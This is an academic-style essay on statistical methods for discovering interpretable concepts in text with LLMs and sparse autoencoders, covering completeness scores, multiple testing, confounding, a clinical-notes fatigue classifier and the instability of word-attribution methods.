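Completeness is the share of the predictive signal in the data that the named concepts recover. Economists first used it to compare their theories with machine-learning algorithms, and Dell and Rambachan apply it to lists of discovered concepts. The formula is

completeness = (performance of the concepts − performance of the baseline) ÷ (performance of the benchmark − performance of the baseline).

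Performance can be any measure of prediction on held-out data, such as AUC or R². The baseline is how well someone could predict without the concepts, for example by guessing. The benchmark is a flexible model that predicts the outcome from the texts themselves, usually using their embeddings.

Suppose guessing has an AUC of 0.50, a model trained on embeddings reaches 0.75, and a list of concepts reaches 0.70. The concepts recover 0.20 of the model's 0.25 improvement over guessing, so their completeness is 80 percent. If a better model later reaches 0.80, the list's completeness falls to 67 percent, even though the concepts predict as well as before. High completeness can therefore result from good concepts or from a weak comparison model.

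### Five themes in child-protection notes

When someone reports a family in Michigan, an investigator visits the home, interviews the family and contacts people such as teachers and doctors. The investigator then predicts whether the child is at risk and uses that prediction to decide whether to open a case. Jason Baron and colleagues compared these decisions with an algorithm trained on structured data, meaning facts in the fixed fields of the agency's records. In their 2026 working paper, which Dell and Rambachan summarise, 36 percent of investigators outperformed the algorithm. How these investigators used the structured data did not explain their advantage, so Baron and colleagues looked for an explanation in the case notes.

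Baron and colleagues trained a model to predict from a note's embedding whether the investigator had opened a case. Families with alarming records probably also get alarming notes, so they separately predicted each family's risk from the structured data alone and sorted the cases into bins of similar predicted risk. Within each bin, they compared the notes that scored highest with those that scored lowest. These families looked alike in the records, so the difference in scores had to come from the text.

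An LLM read the contrasting notes and named five themes:

- corroborated harm or injury, such as bruises on someone's arms and neck
- absent, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse
- corroboration that the child receives adequate care, such as children who said they felt safe in a home with working water and electricity
- an absent caregiver, an unstable placement or abandonment
- a caregiver who involves the child in dangerous or exploitative conduct

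On held-out notes, the five themes recovered about 84 percent of the predictive signal captured by the model trained on embeddings, measured against a baseline of guessing (an AUC of 0.5). This is a high figure for so few themes. But because the baseline is guessing, the figure includes anything the agency could have predicted from its records, so it does not measure what the notes add to them.

The themes also helped distinguish the better investigators, who were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record that a child was receiving adequate care and 7.3 points more likely to record ambiguous or contradictory evidence. Dell and Rambachan connect this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports one's first impression. A standard remedy is to look deliberately for evidence against that impression.

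That explanation is plausible, but the person who writes the note also makes the decision. An investigator who has already decided not to open a case has a reason to mention the working electricity, so the themes may partly describe how investigators justify decisions rather than how they reach them. The better investigators may look harder for reassuring evidence, or they may see the same things as their colleagues and write more of them down. The notes aren't enough to resolve this, but the answer to a follow-up question from Dell and Rambachan could be. They suggest asking whether training weaker investigators to search for disconfirming evidence would improve their decisions.

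### Twenty concepts from explanations of inflation

Peter Andre and colleagues asked American households to explain in their own words why inflation had risen. They used an open question because a list of possible causes, though easier to analyse, would have assumed the explanations they hoped to discover. They read every answer and coded by hand which causes each respondent mentioned and how they connected them.

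Dell and Rambachan tried to automate this work with the method used on the headlines. They had 2,951 answers, held out 589, and obtained 20 named sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that predicted how much inflation a respondent expected. They then used the held-out answers to compare how well different sets of information predicted this expectation.

| Information used | Number of variables | R² |
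|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 10 | 0.108 |
| Structured data and 20 named concepts | 30 | 0.147 |
| Structured data and 20 unnamed SAE features | 30 | 0.167 |
| Structured data and hand-coded features | 489 | 0.184 |

The structured data alone had an R² of 0.108. Adding hand-coding raised it to 0.184, a gain of 0.076. Adding the named concepts instead raised it to 0.147, a gain of 0.039, or 51 percent of the gain from hand-coding. Adding the unnamed features instead raised it to 0.167, a gain of 0.059. Dell and Rambachan report this as 77 percent of the hand-coding gain, though the rounded values in the table give slightly more.

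Replacing each feature with its name lowered the figure from 77 to 51 percent, a loss of about a third of what the features contributed. The 51 percent is only a rough estimate, because the R² values would shift somewhat in another sample of 589 answers, and a ratio of two small differences would shift more.

The scores of 84 percent for the Michigan themes and 51 percent for the inflation concepts cannot show which were more successful, because the two studies used different performance measures, baselines and benchmarks (a model trained on embeddings for Michigan, human coding for inflation). The baseline alone can make a large difference. If the inflation study had started from an R² of zero, which is what predicting the same average for everyone would give, the 30 variables that include the named concepts would have scored 0.147 ÷ 0.184, or 80 percent. Most of that would have come from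 the ten structured variables.

A list of concepts could in principle score above 100 percent by finding things in the answers that the human coders had missed. Some of the 20 concepts closely matched hand-coded features, including those about monetary policy, the energy crisis, government spending and supply chains. Others predicted expectations without a close match, including explicit blame of President Biden, particularly by nickname, as well as pipeline shutdowns and government "giveaways". The method missed some of the coders' categories and added a few concepts of its own, so the 51 percent does not mean that it rediscovered half of their categories.

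### How many findings to expect by chance

Completeness does not protect against chance findings. A researcher who tests 10,000 concepts unrelated to the outcome, at the usual 5 percent threshold, should expect 500 (10,000 × 0.05) to appear statistically significant, and an LLM could give most of them a readable name.

In practice, an experiment will affect a few of the concepts. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example in which an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if the tests detect all 100, about 5 percent of the other 9,900 will also pass by chance. That is 495 false findings in a list of 595, so 83 percent of the list is wrong. If the tests miss some real effects, the percentage is higher.

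The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, the threshold for each concept falls from 0.05 to 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5 percent. In the pipeline that Dell and Rambachan cite, only 13 of 3,296 candidates survived correction. Without it, about 165 would have passed even if every candidate had been false. Some of the other 3,283 may still be real effects that were too small to detect in the available data.

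A correction for multiple testing is accurate only if it counts every candidate tested. If a researcher looks at the test results, discards 3,000 weak candidates and corrects for the remaining 296, the threshold will be about 11 times too lenient. Readers can't detect this from the published list, because a concept that passed looks the same whether the correction counted 296 candidates or 3,296.

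### Allowing a few false findings

Carlson wants to test thousands of concepts on surveys with only a few hundred answers. A Bonferroni correction would often leave little to report. Carlson would instead fix the list of concepts in advance, test all of them, and accept a small, stated number of errors.

The list comes from an SAE that other researchers had already trained on the internal state of Gemma, an open-weight LLM, as it processed a large general collection of text. When Gemma processes a survey answer, each SAE feature gets a 1 if it is active on any word and a 0 otherwise, so each answer becomes a row of several thousand zeros and ones. Movva and colleagues trained their SAEs on the texts they were studying and then kept the features that best predicted the outcome. Carlson does neither, so a small survey is enough and the researcher has fewer opportunities to steer the results.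 Carlson leaves out almost no features except duplicates and those that never occur in the answers.

Each feature then gets its own test. In an experiment, the test compares how often the feature occurs in answers from people who received the treatment and in answers from people who did not. With 5,000 features there are 5,000 tests, and many of them are related because an answer that mentions "demand" probably also mentions "consumers".

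To decide which results count as findings, the researcher chooses a number k and keeps the chance of k or more false findings to at most 5 percent. With k at 1, this is the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. With k at 5, the researcher accepts up to four false findings in return for a more lenient threshold. For example, if 10,000 false hypotheses each have a 0.000025 chance of passing, five times the Bonferroni threshold, the expected number of false findings is 0.25. Five or more false findings can then occur at most 5 percent of the time, because five false findings 5 percent of the time would already account for the whole average of 0.25.

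This calculation holds however the tests are related, so it is stricter than necessary. Carlson estimates a better threshold by simulation. The program calculates each respondent's deviation from the average on every feature, then multiplies all of that respondent's deviations by one random number drawn for that respondent. This removes any real effect of the treatment but preserves the tendency of "demand" and "consumers" to occur together. The program then recalculates every test result and records the fifth largest. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the value that the fifth-largest result exceeds in only 5 percent of the simulations. A real result above that threshold counts as a finding, and further rounds can add more.

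Carlson proves that this works for large samples even when there are far more concepts than respondents, provided k is small. Researchers can check whether their k is small enough by assigning people to imaginary treatment groups at random and running the whole procedure. Any findings are then false because the groups are imaginary. In simulations based on one of the inflation experiments, false findings stayed within the limit except in the smallest sample (150 people) with k set to 1.

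In the last step, an LLM names each feature by reading the ten answers in which it was most active, with the relevant words marked, and writing a short description. The SAE's features already had descriptions based on the general text it was trained on, but Carlson expects names based on the survey answers to be better. A second LLM, given only the name, then judges whether it fits each answer in held-out data. The score is the share of answers for which this judgement matches whether the feature was active, and Carlson calls a finding well interpreted if the score is above 0.75.

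This score can be misleading for rare features. If a feature is active in 10 of 100 answers and the second LLM classifies none of the 100 as fitting the name, its classifications still match the feature's activity on 90 answers. The name scores 0.90 without identifying any relevant answer. Carlson also defines scores based on precision and recall, which would reveal the problem, but uses simple agreement in the reanalyses.

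### What the reanalyses found

Carlson applied the framework to experiments from three published studies, using both k = 1 and k = 5.

| Experiment | People | Concepts tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Judging why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
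| Writing an email with access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

The first two experiments are by Andre and colleagues. In one, some households read an expert's explanation that blamed inflation on demand built up during the pandemic. A day later, the researchers asked all the households for their own explanations. Andre and colleagues coded the answers by hand and found that this explanation was 37.8 percentage points more common among households that had read it. Carlson found an increase of nearly the same size in a feature labelled with words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending". This agreement is good evidence that the framework can recover a large effect without researchers specifying it in advance.

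Andre and colleagues had also found that mentions of the energy crisis fell by 7.9 points. In the reanalysis, no feature about energy fell significantly, but several about the war in Ukraine and international actors did. Carlson suggests that the treatment may have shifted attention from global causes to domestic ones. That is possible, but the missing energy result is weak support for it, because a feature has to pass a much stricter threshold when it is one of 5,420, and a real drop of 7.9 points could easily fail. The reanalysis also found changes that the coders had no category for, including more expressions of greed and more references to Biden taking office.

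The second inflation experiment shows the advantage of a larger k most clearly. Some people read a news article of their choice about inflation, while others read about tourist attractions in Miami. With k at 1, there were three findings, none of them informative. One was the word "a" or "an" before "result". With k at 5, there were 17, including more talk of supply and demand, which the original researchers had also found, and of labour shortages, which they had not. Roughly speaking, a reader can be confident that at least 13 of the 17 findings are real, but nobody knows which ones, so a claim about labour shortages in particular needs another test.

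In the police experiment, by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, participants saw a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. In one version, the person had joined after reading an article with evidence for the campaign's position, and in the other, before reading it. Participants then explained why they thought the person had joined. With k at 1, all five findings were about articles or cited sources. With k at 5, the findings also included academic credentials, up by nearly 10 points, and being persuaded by arguments, up by about 7. Bursztyn and colleagues had investigated both ideas in separate experiments, which serve as an independent check on the framework, although someone who knows their results may find it easier to pick out the matching concepts.

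In the fourth experiment, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals did writing tasks with or without access to ChatGPT. Those with access worked faster and received higher grades for quality. Carlson examined how the writing differed in one task, a sensitive email to a company's staff. The emails written with access contained more reassuring and collaborative language, fewer exclamation marks, and more uses of the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". These differences might explain the higher grades, but the experiment does not show that the graders cared about reassuring language, because Noy and Zhang randomised access to ChatGPT rather than the language itself.

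Three of the most prominent findings in this experiment were about that one phrase, so the 128 findings represent far fewer than 128 separate facts about writing with ChatGPT. The sample of 138 people is also smaller than the smallest in the simulations, where the limit failed for k = 1. The figure of 46 findings in particular may be too optimistic.

An appendix to the paper contains a reanalysis of a survey by Stefanie Stantcheva, in which people completed the sentence "High inflation is caused by...". More than a third of the answers activated a feature named "first-person expressions of uncertainty or ignorance". Stantcheva had coded the answers by topics and keywords and had no category for people who didn't know. This may be the paper's best example of a discovery that depended on not choosing the categories in advance, because a researcher who asks what causes inflation will naturally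 categorize the answers by the causes they mention.

In all of these results, the 5 percent guarantee covers the features but not their names. In the police experiment, a feature named "references to the Washington Post as a cited source" became 14.8 points more common. The feature was active more often, but whether people mentioned the newspaper 14.8 points more often depends on how well the name fits. This is a serious concern because, in the inflation data, replacing features with their names removed about a third of what the features had added to prediction. A researcher can address it as Movva and colleagues did, by labelling texts according to the name and testing those labels.

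### What an untouched test set does not guarantee

A "firewall" around the test data, as Dell and Rambachan call it, makes the origin of a hypothesis irrelevant only when no LLM saw those data in training and the test is whether that single hypothesis predicts the outcome in similar data. Researchers usually want to know more than whether one hypothesis predicts the outcome.

Researchers often want to know which concept matters most. Suppose 20 concepts each raise the outcome by 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and if the errors are independent, the largest will be about 8.7 points on average. A researcher who reports that concept as the strongest will overstate its effect by almost three quarters, even if she left the test data untouched until the test. Correcting for false findings won't fix this, because the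 concept has a real effect. She needs either a statistical correction for having selected the largest estimate, which Dell and Rambachan recommend, or another set of fresh data. If Baron and colleagues singled out evidence of adequate care because it had the largest gap of the five themes, the 10.1 points may be slightly too high for the same reason.

Confounding is a bigger problem, because fresh data of the same kind do not help. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* gives the example of national parks. Talking about them predicts a politician's party, but only because some states have much more public land than others. Randomly held-out speeches will come from the same states, so the concept will pass the test, but it would be a mistake to conclude that parks are a partisan issue. The state is a covariate, a background variable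 related to both the text and the outcome. A fair comparison would use politicians from the same state.

Ignoring a covariate can also hide a real difference. Suppose that before 2011, 30 percent of one party's bills and 10 percent of the other's concerned a certain subject, and that afterwards the figures were reversed. If each party has the same number of bills in both periods, both will average 20 percent overall, and an ordinary search will find no difference. A search can also miss a difference that exists only in a small part of the data.

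The researchers adapted the step that selects SAE features in two ways to deal with these problems. One method lets each feature's weight differ between groups of texts, such as those from before and after 2011. The other subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, so that only differences within groups remain, and gives more weight to texts from small groups. They tested both on summaries of US congressional bills, arranged so that they knew the true differences.

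Neither method worked in every case. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the two collections, the subtraction method recovered the true differences with an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary selection step. Separate weights scored only 0.21, because there were too few texts to estimate them. When the differences reversed between periods, only separate weights found them. A researcher therefore needs some idea of which of these problems she has. Experts also judged hypotheses about real congressional speeches and mathematics lessons, and found those from the new methods more useful than those that only the ordinary method produced.

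Binning the Michigan notes also held a covariate constant, the risk visible in the records. It did not hold the investigator constant, so some of the contrast between notes may reflect who wrote them. No method can adjust for a covariate that nobody has thought of or recorded. Randomised treatments avoid this problem, so it is easier to say what caused the differences in Carlson's reanalyses than in the Michigan notes.

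Even a perfectly isolated test set needs labels. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) warn that researchers who use LLM output as a measurement cannot assess its errors without a validation sample. Without one, seemingly harmless choices of model or prompt can change the results dramatically. A researcher who labels the held-out notes with five different prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result has run five tests for every concept, and should include all five when counting tests.

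Setting data aside for testing also leaves fewer texts for producing hypotheses. Dell and Rambachan ask whether researchers could use each part of the data for both purposes in turn, but point out that the hypotheses would change from one part to the next. Carlson largely avoids the problem by taking the list of concepts from outside the data, and sets aside only 10 to 20 percent for scoring names. With this approach, though, a concept specific to the subject, such as a nickname for a president, may have no feature of its own in an SAE trained on general text.

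Findings like these can count as knowledge even if the SAE and the LLM that suggested the names remain opaque, but researchers have to test the named concepts on data not used to produce them and say which background variables they held constant. They also have to report how many concepts, models and prompts they tried, including those that produced no findings, so that readers can estimate how many of the findings are due to chance. If they claim that a list of concepts explains an outcome, and not just that each concept is related to it, they have to give a completeness figure with its baseline, benchmark and performance measure.

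## Doctors' notes that reveal fatigue: finding out what a classifier reads

The Michigan case notes contained information about the investigators who wrote them as well as the families they described. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) looked for signs of fatigue in emergency doctors' notes. They trained a classifier to tell whether a note came from a doctor with a heavy recent workload, then used its score as a measure of fatigue. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2025.

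Hospitals record when doctors work, but not how tired they are. A doctor on her first shift of the week may be more tired than one on her fifth if she was up all night with a baby. Earlier studies relied on schedules and found that tiredness changes what doctors do, but they found little effect on patients. Measuring tiredness from each note might reveal effects that those studies missed.

### A score trained on work schedules

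Sixty doctors wrote the notes, which covered 129,228 visits to the emergency department of one academic hospital in the United States between 2010 and 2012. Nobody had recorded how tired the doctors were, so the researchers used the work schedule as the training label. A note was high-workload if the doctor who wrote it had worked on at least four other days in the seven days ending with that shift, and low-workload if the doctor had worked on none. The researchers excluded notes by doctors who had worked on one to three other days. For each complaint, such as chest pain or a fall, they took equal numbers of both kinds of note so that the classifier could not infer the label from the complaint. This left 32,784 notes for training and 11,772 for testing.

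Apart from the complaint, the classifier received only 27 numbers for each note. These included its length, its reading level and the share of its words in categories such as pronouns, anger and certainty. Another number measured how predictable the wording was. To calculate it, the researchers took GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, trained it further on the hospital's notes, and computed

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × log₂ p),

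where N is the number of words in the note and p is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the whole note. If GPT-2 gives each word a probability of one half, based on the words before it, the perplexity is 2. If it gives each word a probability of one eighth, the perplexity is 8. A formulaic note has a low perplexity.

The classifier was a logistic regression, so the researchers could read its weights to see how each feature affected the fatigue score. The largest weight in magnitude, −0.271, was for the logarithm of perplexity, so more predictable notes got higher scores. Words of certainty, such as "clear" and "never", raised the score (0.158). First-person words such as "I" lowered it (−0.143), as did words of insight such as "think" and "believe" (−0.125).

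Even these weights are easy to misread, because each one shows the effect of changing one number while the others stay fixed. The share of negative-emotion words had a weight of −0.087 but by itself barely correlated with workload, probably because it overlaps with the separate shares for anger, anxiety and sadness.

On the test notes, the classifier had an AUC of 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. This is weak for predicting schedules, but Hsu and colleagues did not want perfect predictions. A doctor's recent workload is the same for every note she writes on a shift, while her tiredness may change from hour to hour. If a bad night's sleep affects notes in the same way as a hard week, a doctor with a light recent workload can get a high score. That score would be an error according to the training label, even though the doctor was tired. Because a bad classifier would also make errors, the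 researchers compared the scores with other signs of tiredness that they had not used in training.

Scores were higher for patients who arrived between 1 and 6 a.m., when only the overnight doctor saw new patients. They were also higher when a doctor's shifts had started at more varied hours over the past week, and when she had already seen more patients that shift. In each comparison, the researchers controlled for the doctor, the complaint, the patient's age, sex and race, and the date.

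They then looked at how well doctors decided whom to test for a heart attack. The tests are invasive, so doctors want a high yield, which is the share of tests that find something. Among 1,017 tested patients, a fatigue score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 17.9 percent lower yield. The number of days worked showed no detectable relation to yield. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?*, which describes the published version, gives the drop as 19 percent. A lower yield means that more patients had a test that found nothing, but it does not show that tired doctors missed heart attacks.

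### Tiredness or a shortcut?

The score would be a discovery if it measured tiredness itself rather than a shortcut, meaning something else that happened to go with heavy schedules at this hospital.

The study rules out some shortcuts. All the notes came from one department, so the classifier cannot have learned to tell departments apart, but nobody knows whether the score works elsewhere. The same 60 doctors appear in the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned the style of doctors who tend to work many days in a row. But the score still rose with workload when the researchers compared notes by the same doctor. Patients' age, sex and race did not differ with workload, and only ten of 154 complaints differed at the 5 percent threshold, where chance alone would produce about eight.

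The type of shift is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers balanced the training notes by complaint but not by hour. If busy weeks contain more night shifts, the classifier may have learned what night notes look like, and it would then score them higher whether or not the doctors were tired. A steady rise in scores through the night would be more convincing evidence of fatigue. The scores did rise, but the slope was only 1.3 times its standard error, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

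The classifier may also be relying on template wording. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) warns that models trained on notes full of templates and automatically imported data learn associations that do not hold in other hospitals or later years.

To guard against this, the fatigue researchers cut the text that the hospital's software had generated at the beginning and end of each note. The classifier also never received the words themselves, so no single template phrase could determine the score. But template text in the middle of a note would still make the note more predictable. If tired doctors paste in more of it, the score reflects a real effect of tiredness, but that effect could disappear when the hospital changes its software.

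Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the research question. *CausaLM* (2020) gives an invented example in which a classifier diagnoses depression from a doctor's wordy style. The style is a shortcut there because the researcher wants to know about the patient. The fatigue study is about the doctor, so the style is relevant evidence and the patient's condition is the potential shortcut.

The argument for the score is weakest in its treatment of the patient. Suppose a note becomes one point more predictable after a hard week, after a bad night's sleep, or when the patient has an ordinary sprain. A classifier that relies on predictability will give the same score in all three cases. Hsu and colleagues offer a proof that the score captures tiredness from any cause. The proof drops the patient because patients do not differ with workload, but it assumes the same of bad nights, and the conclusion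 depends on keeping them in. The patient's influence disappears only if patients and tiredness change a note in different ways. This is doubtful for predictability, since an ordinary case tends to produce an ordinary note.

This affects the result on heart attacks. A patient with vague chest pain may get both a generic note and a negative test, even if the doctor is well rested. The researchers held the complaint constant, but "chest pain" covers both vague and alarming cases. The estimate was also only about twice its standard error, just enough to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

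The scores also differed by patients' race and ethnicity. Notes about Black patients scored higher than notes about white patients, and the difference was more than twice the gap between night and day notes. For Hispanic patients the difference was nearly four times that gap, and was similar for English and Spanish speakers. Doctors' workload did not vary with patients' race, so schedules cannot explain this. The researchers use "fatigue" broadly, to include reduced attention, and suspect a hidden inequality in care. If they are right, the finding is important, but it is more about how doctors treat different patients than about how tired the doctors are.

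The comparison with machine-written notes shows most clearly what the score measures. In the preprint, the researchers had their version of GPT-2 write the patient's history for 1,471 notes. The machine-written histories scored 8 percent above the average and the real ones 66 percent below it. This 74-point gap appears to be the source of the headline claim that LLM notes look 74 percent more tired, although the figure in the preprint's abstract is 17 percent. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable next word, its histories scored 189 percent above the average.

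This test is close to circular because the classifier gives the most weight to how predictable a note is to GPT-2, and GPT-2's own writing is naturally predictable to it. GPT-2 does not get tired, so the high scores of its notes suggest that the classifier detects formulaic writing whatever the cause. GPT-2 is also far weaker than current LLMs, whose notes may look quite different. A better test would measure doctors' sleep or alertness directly, at another hospital, and compare the results with the scores of their notes.

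### Which words drove a decision

Anyone could raise these doubts about the fatigue score because its 27 inputs and their weights are readable. Most text classifiers take in the words themselves and combine them through millions of weights. To find out what such a classifier responds to, researchers usually use attribution methods, which score each word's influence on the output. But different methods can give the same word very different scores, even in a very short note.

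Suppose an opaque classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that whoever wrote the invented note "Clearly viral, certainly not cardiac" was tired. Only "clearly" and "certainly" affect this probability. It stays at 0.8 if one of them is removed, but falls to 0.3 if both are.

The simplest method is to remove one word at a time and measure how much the output changes. Removing either "clearly" or "certainly" leaves the output at 0.8, because the other word is still there. Both words therefore score zero, although together they account for the whole difference between 0.8 and 0.3.

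LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes words in many random combinations and fits a simple model to the results. In the survey by Choudhary and colleagues, the simple model g is the one that best balances two aims, staying close to the classifier f near the original text and remaining simple. For a straight-line model this means minimising

sum over altered texts of: closeness to the original × (f − g)².

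For the invented note, only four combinations matter: both words, either one alone, or neither. If all four count equally, the best fit is

g = 0.425 + 0.25 (if "clearly" is present) + 0.25 (if "certainly" is present).

Both words now get credit, but g gives 0.925 for the full note, while the classifier gives 0.8. The scores also depend on the setting for closeness. If texts with one word missing are weighted much more heavily than the text with both missing, both scores fall towards zero.

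A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, calculated over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. Whichever of "clearly" and "certainly" is added first raises the output from 0.3 to 0.8 and gets 0.5, while the other gets 0. Each word averages 0.25, and the two scores add up to the true difference of 0.5. But a note of 30 words has more than a billion combinations of words, so programs such as SHAP have to estimate the values from a sample.

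Gradient methods use the classifier's internal arithmetic to calculate how much the output would change if a word's embedding changed very slightly. Suppose the classifier adds up the evidence from both words but caps the total at what one word alone provides. With both words present, the sum is well above the cap, so a slight change to either word has no effect and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradients over many steps between a blank text and the full note. Each word affects the output only over the first half of this path, which again gives 0.25 each.

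Attention weights show how much each word's internal representation draws on each of the other words in a transformer, the type of network behind most current text models. They are easy to display, but a model can draw on a word without that word changing its answer. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) report in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that several studies have questioned whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's answers.

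Removing words can also leave a text that no doctor would write. Moradi and Samwald (2020) argue in *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* that explanations based on such texts can mislead. Their method leaves the texts intact and looks for sets of medical concepts that often occur when a classifier gives a particular answer. For example, the pair "combination chemotherapy" and "small cell carcinoma of lung" often occurred in texts that one classifier labelled as treatment of a disease. The method can find words that matter only together, but it cannot show that the classifier relies on them.

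### How well word scores hold up

A common test of faithfulness removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the output falls. A second test keeps only those words and checks whether the output stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the usual names for these tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For the invented note, removing "clearly" and "certainly" together lowers the output by 0.5, and keeping only those two words leaves it at 0.8, so a method that picks them passes both tests. But these tests also rely on unnatural texts.

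In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in some film reviews and online comments by inserting invented words that determined the label. In the hardest version, the label depended on the order of two words. Classifiers trained on data that included these texts got almost every test text with a planted shortcut right, while classifiers trained on the original data got half right, no better than guessing. The researchers therefore knew that the planted words were the important ones, and could check whether each method ranked them at the top.

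Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. A method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT, a widely used transformer. Small choices, such as how to turn a list of gradients into one score per word, made a large difference. In an ordinary film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling one. The test covers only shortcuts that consist of particular words, so it provides little evidence about cues such as predictability, which can't be traced to any single word.

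Even if a method is faithful to one classifier, a researcher may learn little about the notes from it when an equally good classifier would have relied on other words. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used four data sets and four types of transformer to train pairs of classifiers that were identical except for the random starting values of their final layers. For texts on which both classifiers gave the same answer, they compared the quarter of the words that each method ranked highest for each classifier. They measured overlap as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of ten words that share eight overlap by 67 percent.

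| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between a trained classifier and one with random final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over slightly altered inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of about two thirds means that the two lists share roughly eight words in ten. It is more worrying that, for the gradient methods, a trained classifier agreed about as well with one whose final layers were random as with another trained one. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the other layers were still trained, but Shapley values did distinguish the two. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one cause of the instability. If a review contains several words of praise for the film, different classifiers can rely on different ones.

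Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, confirm that explanations can change with the random seed used in training. They trained 200 classifiers per data set, each with a different seed, and kept those that performed equally well. When the name "John" marked one class of sentences and "James" the other, the explanations agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the average correlation between one classifier's word scores and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7. Explanations were also less stable for telling news from opinion than for telling astrophysics from mathematics, perhaps because the sciences have more distinctive vocabularies.

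Both results are a problem for studying tiredness this way. Tired doctors differ from rested ones more in style than in vocabulary, and part of the difference is that they leave out phrases such as "I think". A method that scores the words in a note cannot highlight these omissions.

Better attribution methods cannot remove the instability entirely. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay stable across retraining and put every input in order. Suppose "clearly" and "certainly" nearly always occur together. One training run may produce a classifier that relies mainly on "clearly", and the next may produce one that relies mainly on "certainly". A ranking that stays the same across both runs is wrong about at least one classifier. The only way to avoid this error without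 changing the ranking between runs is to report the two words as tied, which leaves them unordered. In the researchers' survey of 77 public data sets, 68 percent had unstable rankings.

They recommend averaging the scores from many retrained models. The number needed is about

2.71 × (spread of the difference between runs ÷ average difference)².

If the average difference between two words' scores is half the spread of that difference across models, 11 models are enough to rank the words with reasonable confidence. If it is a tenth of the spread, 271 are needed. If the words are really equal, no number of models is enough. The average is also more useful for discovery than a single model's result, because we can't learn anything about doctors from chance effects in one training run.

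Some researchers who use word scores for discovery already retrain their models. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) looks for wording that makes exam questions harder for one group of people than for equally able people in another. The researchers suspected that randomness in training would affect their Shapley values, so they trained each model again with a second seed. Two runs can reveal that an explanation is unstable, but they are too few to measure how much it varies.

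Agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for retraining or a direct test, because methods that share assumptions can share mistakes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used attribution methods to score the features of a sparse autoencoder in a small sentiment classifier, then changed the features directly and measured the effect. The methods' scores correlated fairly well with one another (0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects.

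### Why influential words are not yet a hypothesis

Suppose the averaged scores are faithful and stable, and the highest-scoring words are "clear", "stable", "never" and "discharge". To turn this list into a claim about tired doctors, a researcher has to say what the words have in common and predict how notes by tired and rested doctors will differ. One hypothesis is that tired doctors express more certainty.

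The same words also fit other hypotheses. In a medical note, "clear" often belongs to a stock phrase such as "lungs clear", which describes an examination finding rather than the doctor's confidence. Perhaps tired doctors record more routine findings, or paste them from a template. To choose between these explanations, a researcher could count "clear" separately in the examination and in the part where the doctor explains the diagnosis. Coming up with this comparison requires knowledge of how doctors write, which the ranked list does not provide.

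Hsu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by starting from word categories that psychologists had already named. Each category gives a testable claim, for example that a heavy workload goes with a larger share of certainty words. The correlation was 0.075, so that share accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in workload. But a category can contain the wrong words, as "clear" shows, and a fixed set of categories cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to include. The sparse autoencoders used on headlines can propose new concepts, though researchers must check the names.

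### Models that are readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that for important decisions people should use models they can read, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not make a model's internal parts correspond to human concepts or make the model's response to a missing word meaningful.

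The fatigue classifier is a good example of Rudin's approach. In early experiments, logistic regression did about as well as neural networks and other complex models, so choosing a readable model seems to have sacrificed little performance. One input remained opaque, because nobody can fully explain why GPT-2 scores a particular note as predictable.

Concept bottleneck models apply the idea to richer inputs. They score a text for a list of named concepts, then calculate the answer from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum. A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the answer changes. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which reviews versions for text, LLMs now often propose the concepts, so researchers don't have to write the list by hand.

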